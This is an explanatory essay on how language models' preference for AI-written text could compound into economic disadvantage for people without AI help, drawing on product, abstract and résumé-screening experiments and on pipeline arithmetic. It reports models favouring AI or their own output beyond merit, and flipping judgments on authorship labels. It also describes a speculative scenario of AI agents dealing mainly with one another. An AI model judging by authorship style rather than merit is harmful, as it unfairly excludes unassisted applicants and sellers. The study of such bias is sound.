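# How small AI-favoring biases could compound into large disadvantages for unassisted people

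## What the argument claims

An AI system has an AI-favoring preference if it chooses options that another AI wrote, or that an AI represents, more often than their merits warrant. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce and assess text. Firms and consumers can use them to sort job applications, compare offers or rank search results. Some researchers argue that even modest preferences could build up over many decisions and institutions until people without AI help fall far behind people who have it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had LLMs choose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of the same products, papers and films. On average, the models picked the AI version more often than human judges did, and the researchers argued from this that humans as a class could suffer lasting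 economic harm.

An unassisted person is someone who deals with an institution or a market without an AI writing or acting for them. For example, a furniture restorer might write her own advertisements and letters while the institutions she deals with use AI for their first round of sorting. A marketplace's ranking system decides how high her chairs appear in a search. A buyer's AI assistant compares her listing with three others and recommends one. A model scores her application for a part-time post at a museum before any curator sees it, and when she asks her bank for a loan, another model summarizes her letter in a paragraph for the loan officer. A rival with the same skill and the same chairs has an AI write everything, and each of these systems slightly favors him. Whether she loses a little income or eventually has to give up her trade depends on several further claims, any of which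 could turn out false.

### The chain

The argument begins with a preference for AI-written text beyond what its merits justify. A model that picks an AI-written advertisement because it is clearer has shown no bias. Laurito and colleagues therefore treated human judges' choices as a plausible upper limit on how much of the preference real quality could explain, and counted only the excess as bias. The excess could come from a shared taste, which is a preference for AI-written text whichever model wrote it, or from an own-model preference, which is a model's extra preference for text it wrote itself. Any AI writing tool would help the restorer if the cause is a shared taste, but she would have to guess which model her bank uses if it is an own-model preference. Search researchers use the term "source bias" for the related tendency of ranking systems to place AI-written text above human-written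 text with the same meaning.

All of these concern who wrote a text, but models can also favor AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10 percent, with every other detail of the job unchanged. A model could have this bias and still treat the restorer's letter fairly.

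The preference then has to recur, since an unassisted applicant would lose only one job to a single biased reader. Recurrence is especially damaging under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that judge alike, so a second application gets much the same reading as the first. The effects must also carry forward. For example, an unassisted seller who misses a sale also misses the review that might have come with it, and the next buyer's assistant may take the number of reviews into account.

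In response, people who suspect that plain human prose puts them at a disadvantage will delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal on someone's behalf by taking actions such as applying, buying or negotiating. If everyone could delegate on equal terms, the disadvantage would go no further than the price of a subscription. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that some people cannot delegate on equal terms, because they lack the money or the social and cultural resources that make such tools easy to use. Agentic inequality means differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in the agents' quality and number.

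The last claim is that markets do not correct the problem. A bank that turns away sound borrowers because of their prose loses business to a bank that reads more carefully, and the economist Gary Becker showed that perfect competition erodes the impact of biased employers over time. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that bias can persist in newer models that allow for market friction or limited rationality. In one of these models, from *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers* (Lang, Manove and Dickens, 2005), firms post wages, workers choose where to apply, and employers may choose arbitrarily among equally qualified applicants. Mild discriminatory tastes then produce large wage gaps. However, the model is about race and wages, so applying it to AI evaluators requires a separate argument.

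Laurito and colleagues measured only the preference. They present everything after it as theoretical discussion, in the form of two scenarios.

### Assistants and closed agents

In the scenario that Laurito and colleagues call conservative, AI remains an assistant. Companies and institutions that receive many applications, proposals or offers use LLMs to help sort them, and the LLMs favor those written with help from a state-of-the-art model. A chair restorer can avoid this disadvantage by buying access to such a model, though the money does not improve her chairs. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access a "gate tax", a useful term for a cost that people must pay only to avoid being passed over by AI evaluators. Those who cannot pay lose opportunities, and those who do pay also suffer a direct financial injustice, because they are paying to avoid the effects of somebody else's defective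 judgment.

Laurito and colleagues could not tell whether language models are biased against human prose in general or against the traces of class, race or nationality that it carries and AI prose mostly lacks. If the second explanation is even partly right, the bias would be strongest against the writers with the least access to good AI tools.

They concede that a divide could open in this scenario without any bias, because people with better writing tools produce better pitches, and a fair evaluator would reward them. Bias would widen the gap beyond what differences in the goods, or in how well the text describes them, can justify. In practice the two effects would be hard to separate, and a restorer who keeps losing sales cannot tell which is responsible.

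In their second scenario, which they label speculative, LLM-based agents, or firms built closely around proprietary models, take part in the economy as independent actors. The best text generation may then be available only to them. An AI-favoring preference would lead these actors to deal increasingly with one another, pushing humans to the edge of the economy, some groups faster than others. Here too, a similar sorting could happen without bias, for instance if agents could deal with one another faster than with humans.

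The two scenarios harm different people. In the conservative one, AI remains an assistant, and unassisted people lose out to people with better tools. In the speculative one, the leading models are no longer for sale, so the restorer and her AI-using rival are both shut out. Subsidized access to AI would help in the first scenario but do little in the second, where she might have more use for a human channel, meaning a guaranteed way to deal with a person instead of an AI system. The speculative scenario also overlaps with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

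### Adding, multiplying and reinforcing

The word "compound" can describe several processes by which small biases grow, each with quite different arithmetic. The selection ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's pass rate divided by the favored group's, helps to distinguish them. If assistants recommend the restorer's chairs to 9 percent of the buyers who consider them, and her rival's to 10 percent, the ratio is 0.9.

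Small disadvantages add up over many separate decisions, but repetition alone doesn't compound them. Suppose an unassisted seller sells 90 chairs for every thousand potential buyers while her rival sells 100. With ten thousand buyers, her shortfall grows from 10 chairs to 100, a larger loss of income, but the ratio of her sales to his is still 0.9. Repetition can even narrow the relative gap when she needs only one success. If they each apply for twenty jobs, with chances of 9 and 10 percent per application, she has about an 85 percent chance of at least one offer and he has about an 88 percent chance, a ratio of about 0.97. This depends on the employers judging independently, and algorithmic monoculture removes that independence.

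An unassisted applicant's disadvantage compounds when she must pass several screening stages in a row. If a museum screens letters, then scores a written test, then a recorded interview, then a work proposal, and unassisted applicants pass each stage at 0.9 times the rate of AI-assisted applicants, the ratio for the whole sequence is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used in the United States, a selection ratio below 0.8 signals possible adverse impact. Each stage is above that threshold, but the sequence as a whole is well below it. The calculation assumes that the bias applies again at each stage to the remaining applicants. A written test with right and wrong answers, for example, may add nothing to the disadvantage.

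Disadvantage reinforces itself when one result changes the odds of the next, as when the restorer's missed sales leave her with fewer reviews and the next assistant ranks her lower for that reason. A simple formula shows how much hangs on this. Let *g* be the gap in standing between her and her rival, *b* the fresh disadvantage that each round brings, and *c* the share of the old gap that carries into the next round. Then

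*g*(next) = *c* × *g*(now) + *b*

If *c* is zero, nothing carries over between rounds and the gap never exceeds *b*. If *c* is between zero and one, the gap rises and then levels off at *b*/(1 − *c*), so a new disadvantage of 5 points each round leads to a gap of 10 points if half carries over and 50 points if nine-tenths does. Halving *b* halves the eventual gap. If *c* is one, the gap grows by *b* each round, and if *c* is above one, it grows without limit for as long as the formula holds. Experiments on single choices estimate something like *b*, but they don't estimate *c*.

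### Cumulative disadvantage

Long before AI, sociologists and economists studied such processes as cumulative advantage and cumulative disadvantage. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how initial advantages in training, position and resources bring further advantages, so that gaps between haves and have-nots "widen until dampened by countervailing processes". His examples were scientists, among whom the famous get most of the credit for joint work, and that credit then brings resources. In *Race Discrimination* (2020), Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer argued that their fellow economists had overlooked how disparities and discrimination reinforce each other, and how disparities in one domain affect discrimination in another. Laurito and colleagues draw on this work when they reason from a preference to its consequences.

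The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes three ways discrimination can accumulate: from parents to children, from an earlier stage to a later one within a single domain such as schooling, and from one domain to another, as when worse housing means worse access to jobs. It also distinguishes effects that add up over time from feedback, in which past discrimination makes future discrimination more likely. One biased decision at a key point can have lasting effects even if no other follows. But the report describes its chapter on the subject as "necessarily quite speculative" because very little research had tried to estimate cumulative effects. It also includes a case in which a disadvantage faded. After the American Civil War, the gap in literacy and occupation between the descendants of slaves and those of free Black people closed within two generations.

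Later research gives better evidence that early disadvantages carry forward. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) asked real hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. One set had distinctively white names and the work experience typical of white applicants. A second had distinctively Black names and the same experience. A third had distinctively Black names and the experience Black applicants would have after the hiring discrimination documented in an earlier field study. Managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first. The name alone made only a small, statistically insignificant difference. Nearly the whole gap came from the experience lost to earlier discrimination, even though the researchers had told the managers how the difference in experience arose.

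In another of their experiments, participants who expected one company to underpay their group put in less effort, and so earned less from a second company that treated everyone alike. If the restorer similarly stopped applying for museum posts, a fair evaluator, human or machine, would later mark her down for her thinner record.

Laurito and colleagues name three ways that small biases toward AI could compound into large disadvantages for people who deal with it. Lost sales and lower pay could limit their access to capital. AI agents that favor other AIs could form networks that humans cannot easily enter. The gaps that bias creates could also make further discrimination statistically valid. If unassisted applicants do end up with weaker records, unassisted prose becomes an accurate sign of a weak record, and even an evaluator with no preference for AI writing has a reason to penalize it.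 Conversable Economist's *how economists and sociologists see racial discrimination differently* (2020) describes a close precedent in the economics of race. A group that expects discrimination may acquire fewer skills, after which even unprejudiced employers produce unequal results. By that stage, removing the original bias would not close the gap.

The comparison with race is imperfect in one respect: nobody can buy their way out of a racial group, but the restorer can start using AI right away if she has the money and wants to. This makes the disadvantage easier to escape, as long as access stays open, but it also makes the gate tax possible.

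Merton also warned that extrapolating "local exponentials" is "notoriously misleading", which applies to any argument of this type. If a process always rewarded the already rich, Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller should together have had nearly all American Nobel laureates in the years just after the prize, but they had only about a third. In the terms of the formula above, *c* need not stay constant as the gap widens. Merton suggested some reasons why it might fall in science: gifted newcomers may avoid working in the shadow of famous elders, poorer universities can outbid rich ones in a few chosen fields, and democratic governments may deliberately spread money around. He offered these as speculation, since nobody had yet studied such processes in science systematically.

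## How strongly AI systems prefer AI-written material in a single choice

Most of what researchers know about the preference comes from experiments in which a model chooses between two texts about the same thing. The best known is by Laurito and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2025.

### Products, papers and films

The researchers collected three kinds of human-written text: descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models then wrote competing versions, two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and three that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B). The same five models later did the choosing, with every chooser paired with every writer.

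For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features without flavor text, and the writing model worked from that list. For papers, the model read the full text without its abstract and had to keep to a word limit, because AI abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it got only the title and year and relied on what it had learned in training. The film test is therefore the least controlled of the three, since a model might cover different parts of the plot than the Wikipedia editor did.

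The chooser then received a human-written text and an AI-written text about the same item, without authors' names, and had to recommend one. The items were marketplace products, papers for a literature review, and films to buy. The chooser received each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Because both texts described the same item, the item itself gave the chooser no reason to favor either one.

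| Text | AI writer | Models chose the AI version | Human judges chose the AI version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

Only the last column measures bias as the researchers define it, and it ranges from 0 to 53 points. A single figure for AI-favoring preference would hide most of this variation. The gaps were by far the largest for product descriptions, and in every category they were larger for text by GPT-4, the stronger model, than for text by GPT-3.5.

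The human figures are much less reliable than the model figures. Laurito and colleagues recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, and only six of them judged each kind of text, so one or two people with unusual taste could shift a percentage a lot. The assistants could also say they had no preference, whereas the models had to recommend one item. The researchers call the human test preliminary. Six readers with unusual taste are unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points, but a gap of 11 or 12 points could easily shrink or grow with a better sample.

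A second weakness probably has the opposite effect, making the preference look weaker than it is. Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Llama picked the first product 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film equally often. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this tendency from favoring either kind of text, but the tendency still pulls the measured preference toward 50 percent. Suppose a model picks the first item in 80 percent of trials regardless of the texts, and in the other 20 percent picks the AI version nine times out of ten. Over both orders, it will pick the AI version in 40 + 18 = 58 percent of trials.

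### Better writing or a liking for the style

Two months later the same journal published a letter about the experiment, Yu's (2025) *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Yu praised the work but doubted that the preference should be described as discrimination by identity. The models were not told who wrote each text, so they may have responded to surface patterns of style that current models favor. Yu also suspected that some of the preference was deserved, because amateur human writing can be less polished than a model's even when the substance is the same.

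Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that most of the human texts were not amateur work, since online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and academics write their abstracts carefully. They partly conceded the point about identity and were willing to call the result a "halo effect", in which a model rates something more highly because its description is written in the characteristic AI style. They argued that this is still a mistake, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence about the product, and that it harms human writers just as much.

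The harder disagreement is about whose judgment sets the standard. Yu suggested that the preferences of models trained to imitate effective communication might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. Kulveit and colleagues replied that "effective" loses its meaning if human readers no longer judge it, and that if AI prose is more effective on AI readers, that is the risk they set out to study. Their answer is convincing for products, where human judges picked the AI version only about a third of the time. It is weaker for papers, because research assistants without training in a field may miss real qualities in an abstract.

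Ratings of fiction support the idea that models and people judge AI writing differently. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) took 100 short stories by people and 100 by five models, hid the authorship, and collected ratings on 11 qualities such as originality and surprise. People rated the two sets similarly, scoring the AI stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. An LLM judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story the maximum on six of them, including creativity, but human stories also scored 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so the ratings cannot show how strongly it would prefer AI stories in a direct choice.

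Smaller models behave similarly with summaries. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nine models compared human and AI summaries of the same articles, and a choice counted only if the model made it whichever summary came first. The models rarely picked the human summary. Their preference for the AI summary was strongest where the two texts shared the least wording, and it held even when the writer was a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. No human readers judged these summaries, so it is unclear how much of the preference arose because the AI summaries were better.

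Part of AI systems' preference for AI-written text may come from layout. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 evaluation of LLM judges, compared five models with human readers on 30 pairs of texts in which only one text used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the models chose the Markdown version 17 to 40 points more often than people did, while GPT-4o roughly agreed with the people. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but if the effect is real, the furniture restorer could get some of the benefit of AI prose by adding bullet points herself.

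Another possible explanation is familiarity, since a model may favor text whose next word it can easily predict. Tutone and colleagues found that stories more predictable to the judging model tended to score higher on all 11 qualities. But *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a 2026 comparison of AI-written stories, contains a counterexample. Its LLM judge preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through a task in steps before answering, 98.3 percent of the time, while people preferred them 55.2 percent of the time. Yet these stories were harder to predict for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that served as judge. Both stories in each pair were AI-written, so the result doesn't directly concern human writers, but it raises the possibility that people using older or cheaper AI tools would also be at a disadvantage.

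### Any AI's prose, or the model's own

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed 21,828 valid trials from the public records of the experiment by Laurito and colleagues to test whether models share a preference for AI-written text or each favor their own. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and he acknowledges that the answer bears on his business. But the data come from the original researchers, and anyone can repeat his calculations.

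For each kind of text the results form a grid, with five writers down the side and five choosers across the top. A cell can be high because one writer's prose appeals to everybody, or because one chooser leans toward AI text whoever wrote it. Żatuchin separated these effects by modeling each cell as

share choosing AI text = overall level + writer's effect + chooser's effect + *γ*

where *γ* applies only if writer and chooser are the same model. In a complete grid *γ* equals the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products these averages are 78.8 and 77.5 percent, a difference of 1.3 points. The difference is −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films, and pooling all three grids gives 1.9.

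To test whether chance could produce that figure, he reassigned which chooser counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 arrangements gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.14), so the data show no detectable own-model preference. A small one could still exist, because the design had a 97 percent chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, an 80 percent chance at 3.4 points, and a lower chance for anything smaller. The choosers' shared preference is much larger, with all five picking GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

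The records also show that single results can be unsteady. Żatuchin had order information for 27 of the runs, and in the median run, order alone decided 40 percent of the items. In the published run that tested GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's film summaries, GPT-3.5 chose the AI version 70 percent of the time, but 142 of its 500 answers were invalid. Another run of the same test gave 54 percent, with 22 invalid answers. This is one more reason to put less weight on the film results than on the product results.

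Own-model preference does appear in other studies. Żatuchin applied his test to a question-answering experiment by Tan and colleagues and got 14.8 points. But in that experiment a model's own text also matched information the model already held, so the test cannot separate a preference for its own text from agreement with the text's content. He also cites a study by Yang and colleagues of 20 LLM judges, of which eight favored their own output and nine marked it down, and a résumé study by Xu and colleagues in which the strength of the bias varied by model.

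All the models Żatuchin analyzed date from 2024 or earlier. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. He had models from the three families write 90 texts, then had each of the three tested models score every text from 0 to 10 for writing quality. After allowing for how generous each judge was and how well each writer wrote, GPT gave texts from its own family 0.34 points more than expected, Gemini gave its own 0.55 more, and Claude gave its own 0.28 less. This suggests that own-model preference may be real in some recent models and reversed in others. But Popov did not compare human and AI versions of the same content, so his results don't show whether the shared taste for AI-written text has persisted, grown or faded in current models.

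### When the text carries a label

In all the comparisons so far, the texts had no labels saying whether a person or an AI wrote them. Adding labels can reverse the preference. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Then they asked 556 people and 13 models which passage fitted the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, which presented Queneau's text as AI-generated and GPT-4's as human. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by the same 14 models. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text.

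| Labels | People | 13 models judging GPT-4's text | 14 models judging text by all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |

Swapping the correct labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 points and models' choices by 34.3. The effect was much the same with neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with labels that called the AI award-winning. For the exercise in Cockney dialect, the models picked GPT-4's version 23 percent of the time when it was labeled correctly and 90 percent of the time when it was labeled as human work. Their explanations changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 called the human-written version "nearly incomprehensible" when it carried the AI label.

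The row without labels also fits poorly with the claim that models generally prefer AI text. Here the models chose GPT-4's version less often than people did, so by Laurito and colleagues' measure they showed no AI-favoring preference. The task was different, because it asked which passage fitted a named style rather than which item to buy, and the human writer was celebrated. Still, the preference evidently depends on the material and the question.

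Popov's results for 2026 models point the same way as the labels experiment but are far smaller. He took four documents he had written himself and changed only the filename each judge saw, for instance to attribute the document to ChatGPT or to Sergey. On the 10-point scale, an AI name lowered a document's mark by 0.09 points with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, compared with a neutral or human name, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude. On the 90 AI-written texts, all three judges marked files with an AI name 0.11 to 0.13 points below files with a human name. Effects on individual documents were larger than these averages. Depending on the document, putting Claude's own name on a file instead of a rival model's lowered its mark by about half a point or raised it by three-quarters.

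Research on whom models trust for advice is similarly unsettled. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested four model families using a survey and a betting task adapted from earlier work on people's trust in algorithms. The models' biases did not form a consistent pattern.

A label could offset some of the restorer's disadvantage, but only if her rivals label their letters honestly. An AI-written letter normally goes out under its sender's name, which is closer to the swapped condition than to the correct one. But the swapped condition also put a false AI label on the human text, so a rival would presumably gain less from a false signature alone.

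### From a pair to a pool

Real choices usually involve more than two options. A simple way to carry a pairwise result over to a larger pool is Luce's choice rule, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option *i* has a weight *w*(*i*), and the chance that the chooser picks it is its weight divided by the total weight in the pool:

*P*(*i*) = *w*(*i*) / (sum of all weights)

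Only the ratios between weights matter, so the human-written option can have a weight of 1 and the AI-written option a weight of *w*. If a chooser prefers the AI-written option in 60 percent of pairs, then *w*/(*w* + 1) = 0.6, so *w* = 1.5. In general, if the chooser prefers the AI-written option in a fraction *p* of pairs, its weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). The table applies this to a pool of ten otherwise equal options, each of which would have a 10 percent chance if the chooser had no preference.

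| Preference for AI text in pairs | Weight of AI text | Chance of a human text among nine AI texts | Chance of a human text among eight other human texts and one AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 70% (films) | 2.3 | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| 78% (papers) | 3.5 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 89% (products) | 8.1 | 1.4% | 5.9% |

Under this rule, the ratio of a human option's chance of selection to an AI option's is the same whatever the size of the pool. If the AI option is chosen in 60 percent of pairwise comparisons, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The ratio falls below 0.8 once the AI option is chosen more than about 56 percent of the time. The human option's absolute chance of selection does depend on the mix of the pool. An unassisted seller loses little when most of her rivals also write for themselves, and a lot when nearly all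 of them use AI.

Some of each weight may reflect merit. If the human judges' choices measure merit, dividing the models' odds by the human odds isolates the bias. For GPT-4's texts, this gives weights of about 1.7 for films and 2.3 for papers, equivalent to choosing the AI-written text in 63 and 69 percent of pairs. The weight for products is much higher, about 14, because the human judges leaned toward the human-written texts. That figure depends heavily on the taste of six people.

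In the second experiment by Haverals and Martin, a correct label cut the odds of choosing the AI text nearly in half, from about 1.20 to 0.66. If labels had the same proportional effect on choices between product descriptions, which nobody has tested, then by the same rough arithmetic the 89 percent preference would fall only to about 82 percent.

In principle, better goods can also make up for plain prose. Suppose the weight of an offer is the appeal of the chair multiplied by the appeal of its description, and the restorer's chair is twice as appealing as her rival's. If her rival's description has 1.5 times the appeal of hers, she still wins 57 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent from a neutral chooser. If it has 3.5 times the appeal, the figure measured for papers, she wins only 36 percent of the time. But Laurito and colleagues always described the same item twice, so we can't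 tell from their data whether the two kinds of appeal multiply in this way. A model might well ignore the prose when one chair is obviously better.

The rule has known weaknesses. It assumes that the chance of choosing the AI version is the same in every pair, but 89 percent is an average over many products. A chooser could reach that average by always taking the AI version of some products and always taking the human version of others. The rule also assumes that adding an option lowers every other option's chance of being chosen by the same proportion. But nine AI-written listings may be so similar that they mostly compete with one another, in which case a human-written listing would be chosen more often than the table suggests.

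## How small differences multiply across the stages of hiring

Employers usually choose in several stages, whereas a shopper's assistant chooses once. A large firm may filter résumés, set a written test and hold a telephone interview before a manager meets anyone, and only the people who pass one stage reach the next. As in the museum example, four mild penalties in a row can multiply into a serious one.

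### The product rule

Suppose a share *p*₁ of a group passes the first stage, a share *p*₂ of those people passes the second, and so on through *k* stages. Each stage multiplies the number of people left by its pass rate, so the chance of getting the job is

*P*(hired) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

The selection ratio for the whole process is then the product of the ratios at each stage:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

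For example, take 10,000 assisted and 10,000 unassisted applicants who face five stages. At every stage, 50 percent of the remaining assisted applicants and 45 percent of the remaining unassisted ones pass.

| After stage | Assisted applicants left | Unassisted applicants left | Selection ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 911 | 0.73 |
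| 4 | 625 | 410 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 313 | 185 | 0.59 |

About 3.1 percent of the assisted applicants get an offer, compared with 1.8 percent of the unassisted. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find that it satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails the rule from the third stage on. Smaller differences take more stages to break the rule. With a ratio of 0.95 at each stage, the cumulative ratio falls below 0.8 at the fifth stage, and with 0.98 it does so at the twelfth.

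*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) derives the same rule for qualified applicants. In its example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and then 2 jobs. If both stages are neutral, the company can expect to hire 0.2 minority applicants. That rises to 0.5 if minority applicants are three times as likely as others to be chosen at either stage and the other stage is neutral. By the same reasoning, a penalty in the résumé screen lowers unassisted applicants' chances of being hired as much as an equal penalty in the final interview.

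The derivation requires the early stages to be fair to everyone who can do the job, not just to people with good résumés. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who has the skills but a bad résumé, because nobody showed them how to write one. Even if an employer treated all good résumés alike when choosing whom to interview, and all good interviewees alike when choosing whom to hire, this candidate would still have no fair chance. The furniture restorer is in much the same position if a model treats plain prose as a sign of a weak applicant.

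### Why scarcity enlarges a small edge

The pass rates in the example were close to one half, but a small advantage matters more when few people pass. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve in each group and AI help adds 0.2 standard deviations. This is about the size of the rating gap that Bohren and colleagues found between résumés with and without the effects of earlier discrimination. A random assisted applicant would then outscore a random unassisted one about 56 percent of the time.

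If the cutoff lies *z* standard deviations above the unassisted average, the share of each group that passes is

unassisted: 1 − Φ(*z*)

assisted: 1 − Φ(*z* − 0.2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Unassisted applicants who pass | Assisted applicants who pass | Assisted rate divided by unassisted rate | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 1.16 | 0.86 |
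| 20% | 26.1% | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 7.4% | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.67 | 0.60 |

The advantage is the same in every row, but a stricter cutoff puts unassisted applicants at a larger disadvantage because assisted applicants are more overrepresented at higher scores. If the groups are equally large, there are *e*^(0.2*x* − 0.02) assisted applicants for every unassisted one at a score of *x* standard deviations above the unassisted average. That is about 1 at the average, 1.46 at two standard deviations above it and 1.79 at three. In this model, the unassisted pass rate falls below 0.8 times the assisted pass rate once fewer than about 29 percent of unassisted applicants pass.

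The effects of low pass rates and repeated screening can also combine. If 5 percent of unassisted applicants pass the résumé screen and half of those remaining pass each of two later stages, with the same advantage of 0.2 every time, the selection ratio for the whole process is 0.67 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.50.

The exact figures depend on scores following a bell curve, which LLM scores may not do. The LLM judge that Tutone and colleagues tested on short stories gave every AI story the top mark for creativity. If many applicants tie at the top, the outcome depends on how the employer breaks the ties.

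### Models that judge résumés

The most direct evidence about hiring comes from Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before LLMs were in wide use, removed the short summary from each, and had LLMs write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest of the résumé. Seven of the models were ones people might use for this, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The other two were very small models, added to study the effect of size. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one, shown in random order, and picked the stronger candidate without seeing the rest of the résumé.

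Xu and colleagues measured own-model preference as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. In a 2026 revision, this gap was 67 to 82 points for six of the seven main models, after statistical controls for features such as length, tone and wording. GPT-4o's gap was 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91 percent of the time. The seventh model, Mistral 7B, had a gap of 28 points, and the smallest model tested, which was not one of the main seven, showed no preference. In the October 2025 version, Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68 to 92 percent.

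Some of the preference may have been reasonable. The AI summaries drew on the whole résumé, so they could mention qualifications that the job seeker's own summary left out. In one sample, the human summary is about customer service and network problems, while GPT-4o's adds a university degree, a second language and work as a nursing aide. A judge who sees only these summaries has good reason to prefer the second. Xu and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the models were told to polish the human summary without adding or removing anything. This test gives a better estimate of the effect of wording alone, and the preference was still strong. The reported coefficients imply gaps of about 47 to 69 points for the same six models, with GPT-4o's gap falling from 82 points to 49.

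It is also unclear how much of this is a preference for a model's own text. When models compared their own summaries with other models', the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Xu and colleagues never asked a model to choose between a human summary and one by a different model, so a general preference for AI-written summaries could explain most of the gap.

To estimate the effect on interviews, the researchers simulated a shortlist:

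1. They drew five people from one occupation.
2. They entered each person twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the model that would do the judging.
3. They shuffled the ten entries and had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B choose exactly four for interviews.
4. They counted how many of the four had AI summaries. Without bias, the average would be two.
5. They repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations.

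The AI summaries were overrepresented on the shortlists in every occupation. Averaged over the three models, applicants who used the evaluator's own model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist. The gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

Xu and colleagues do not give the formula behind these percentages, and the choice of formula changes the results substantially. If "60 percent more likely" refers to the ratio of two chances, the AI summaries took about 2.5 of the four places and the selection ratio was 0.63. If it means a difference of 60 percentage points, as similar wording does in their paired comparisons, the AI summaries took 3.5 places and the selection ratio was 0.14. For the lowest figure, 23 percent, the selection ratio is 0.81 under the first reading and 0.55 under the second.

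No employers or applicants took part. Each person in the simulated pool also competed against a near-copy of themselves, which would not happen in a real applicant pool. The simulation covers only one hiring stage, so it supports an estimate of one *r* in the product rule but provides no evidence that the same penalty recurs at later stages.

The researchers also tried two fixes. In the first, they told the judging model to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the résumé and consider only its content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judging model and the two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table shows the gap in points between the model's own summaries and the human ones.

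| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore origin | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it worked well only for Llama. Voting worked better for all three models, but even at the smallest remaining gap, 23 points, the panel picked the AI summary in about 61 percent of pairs.

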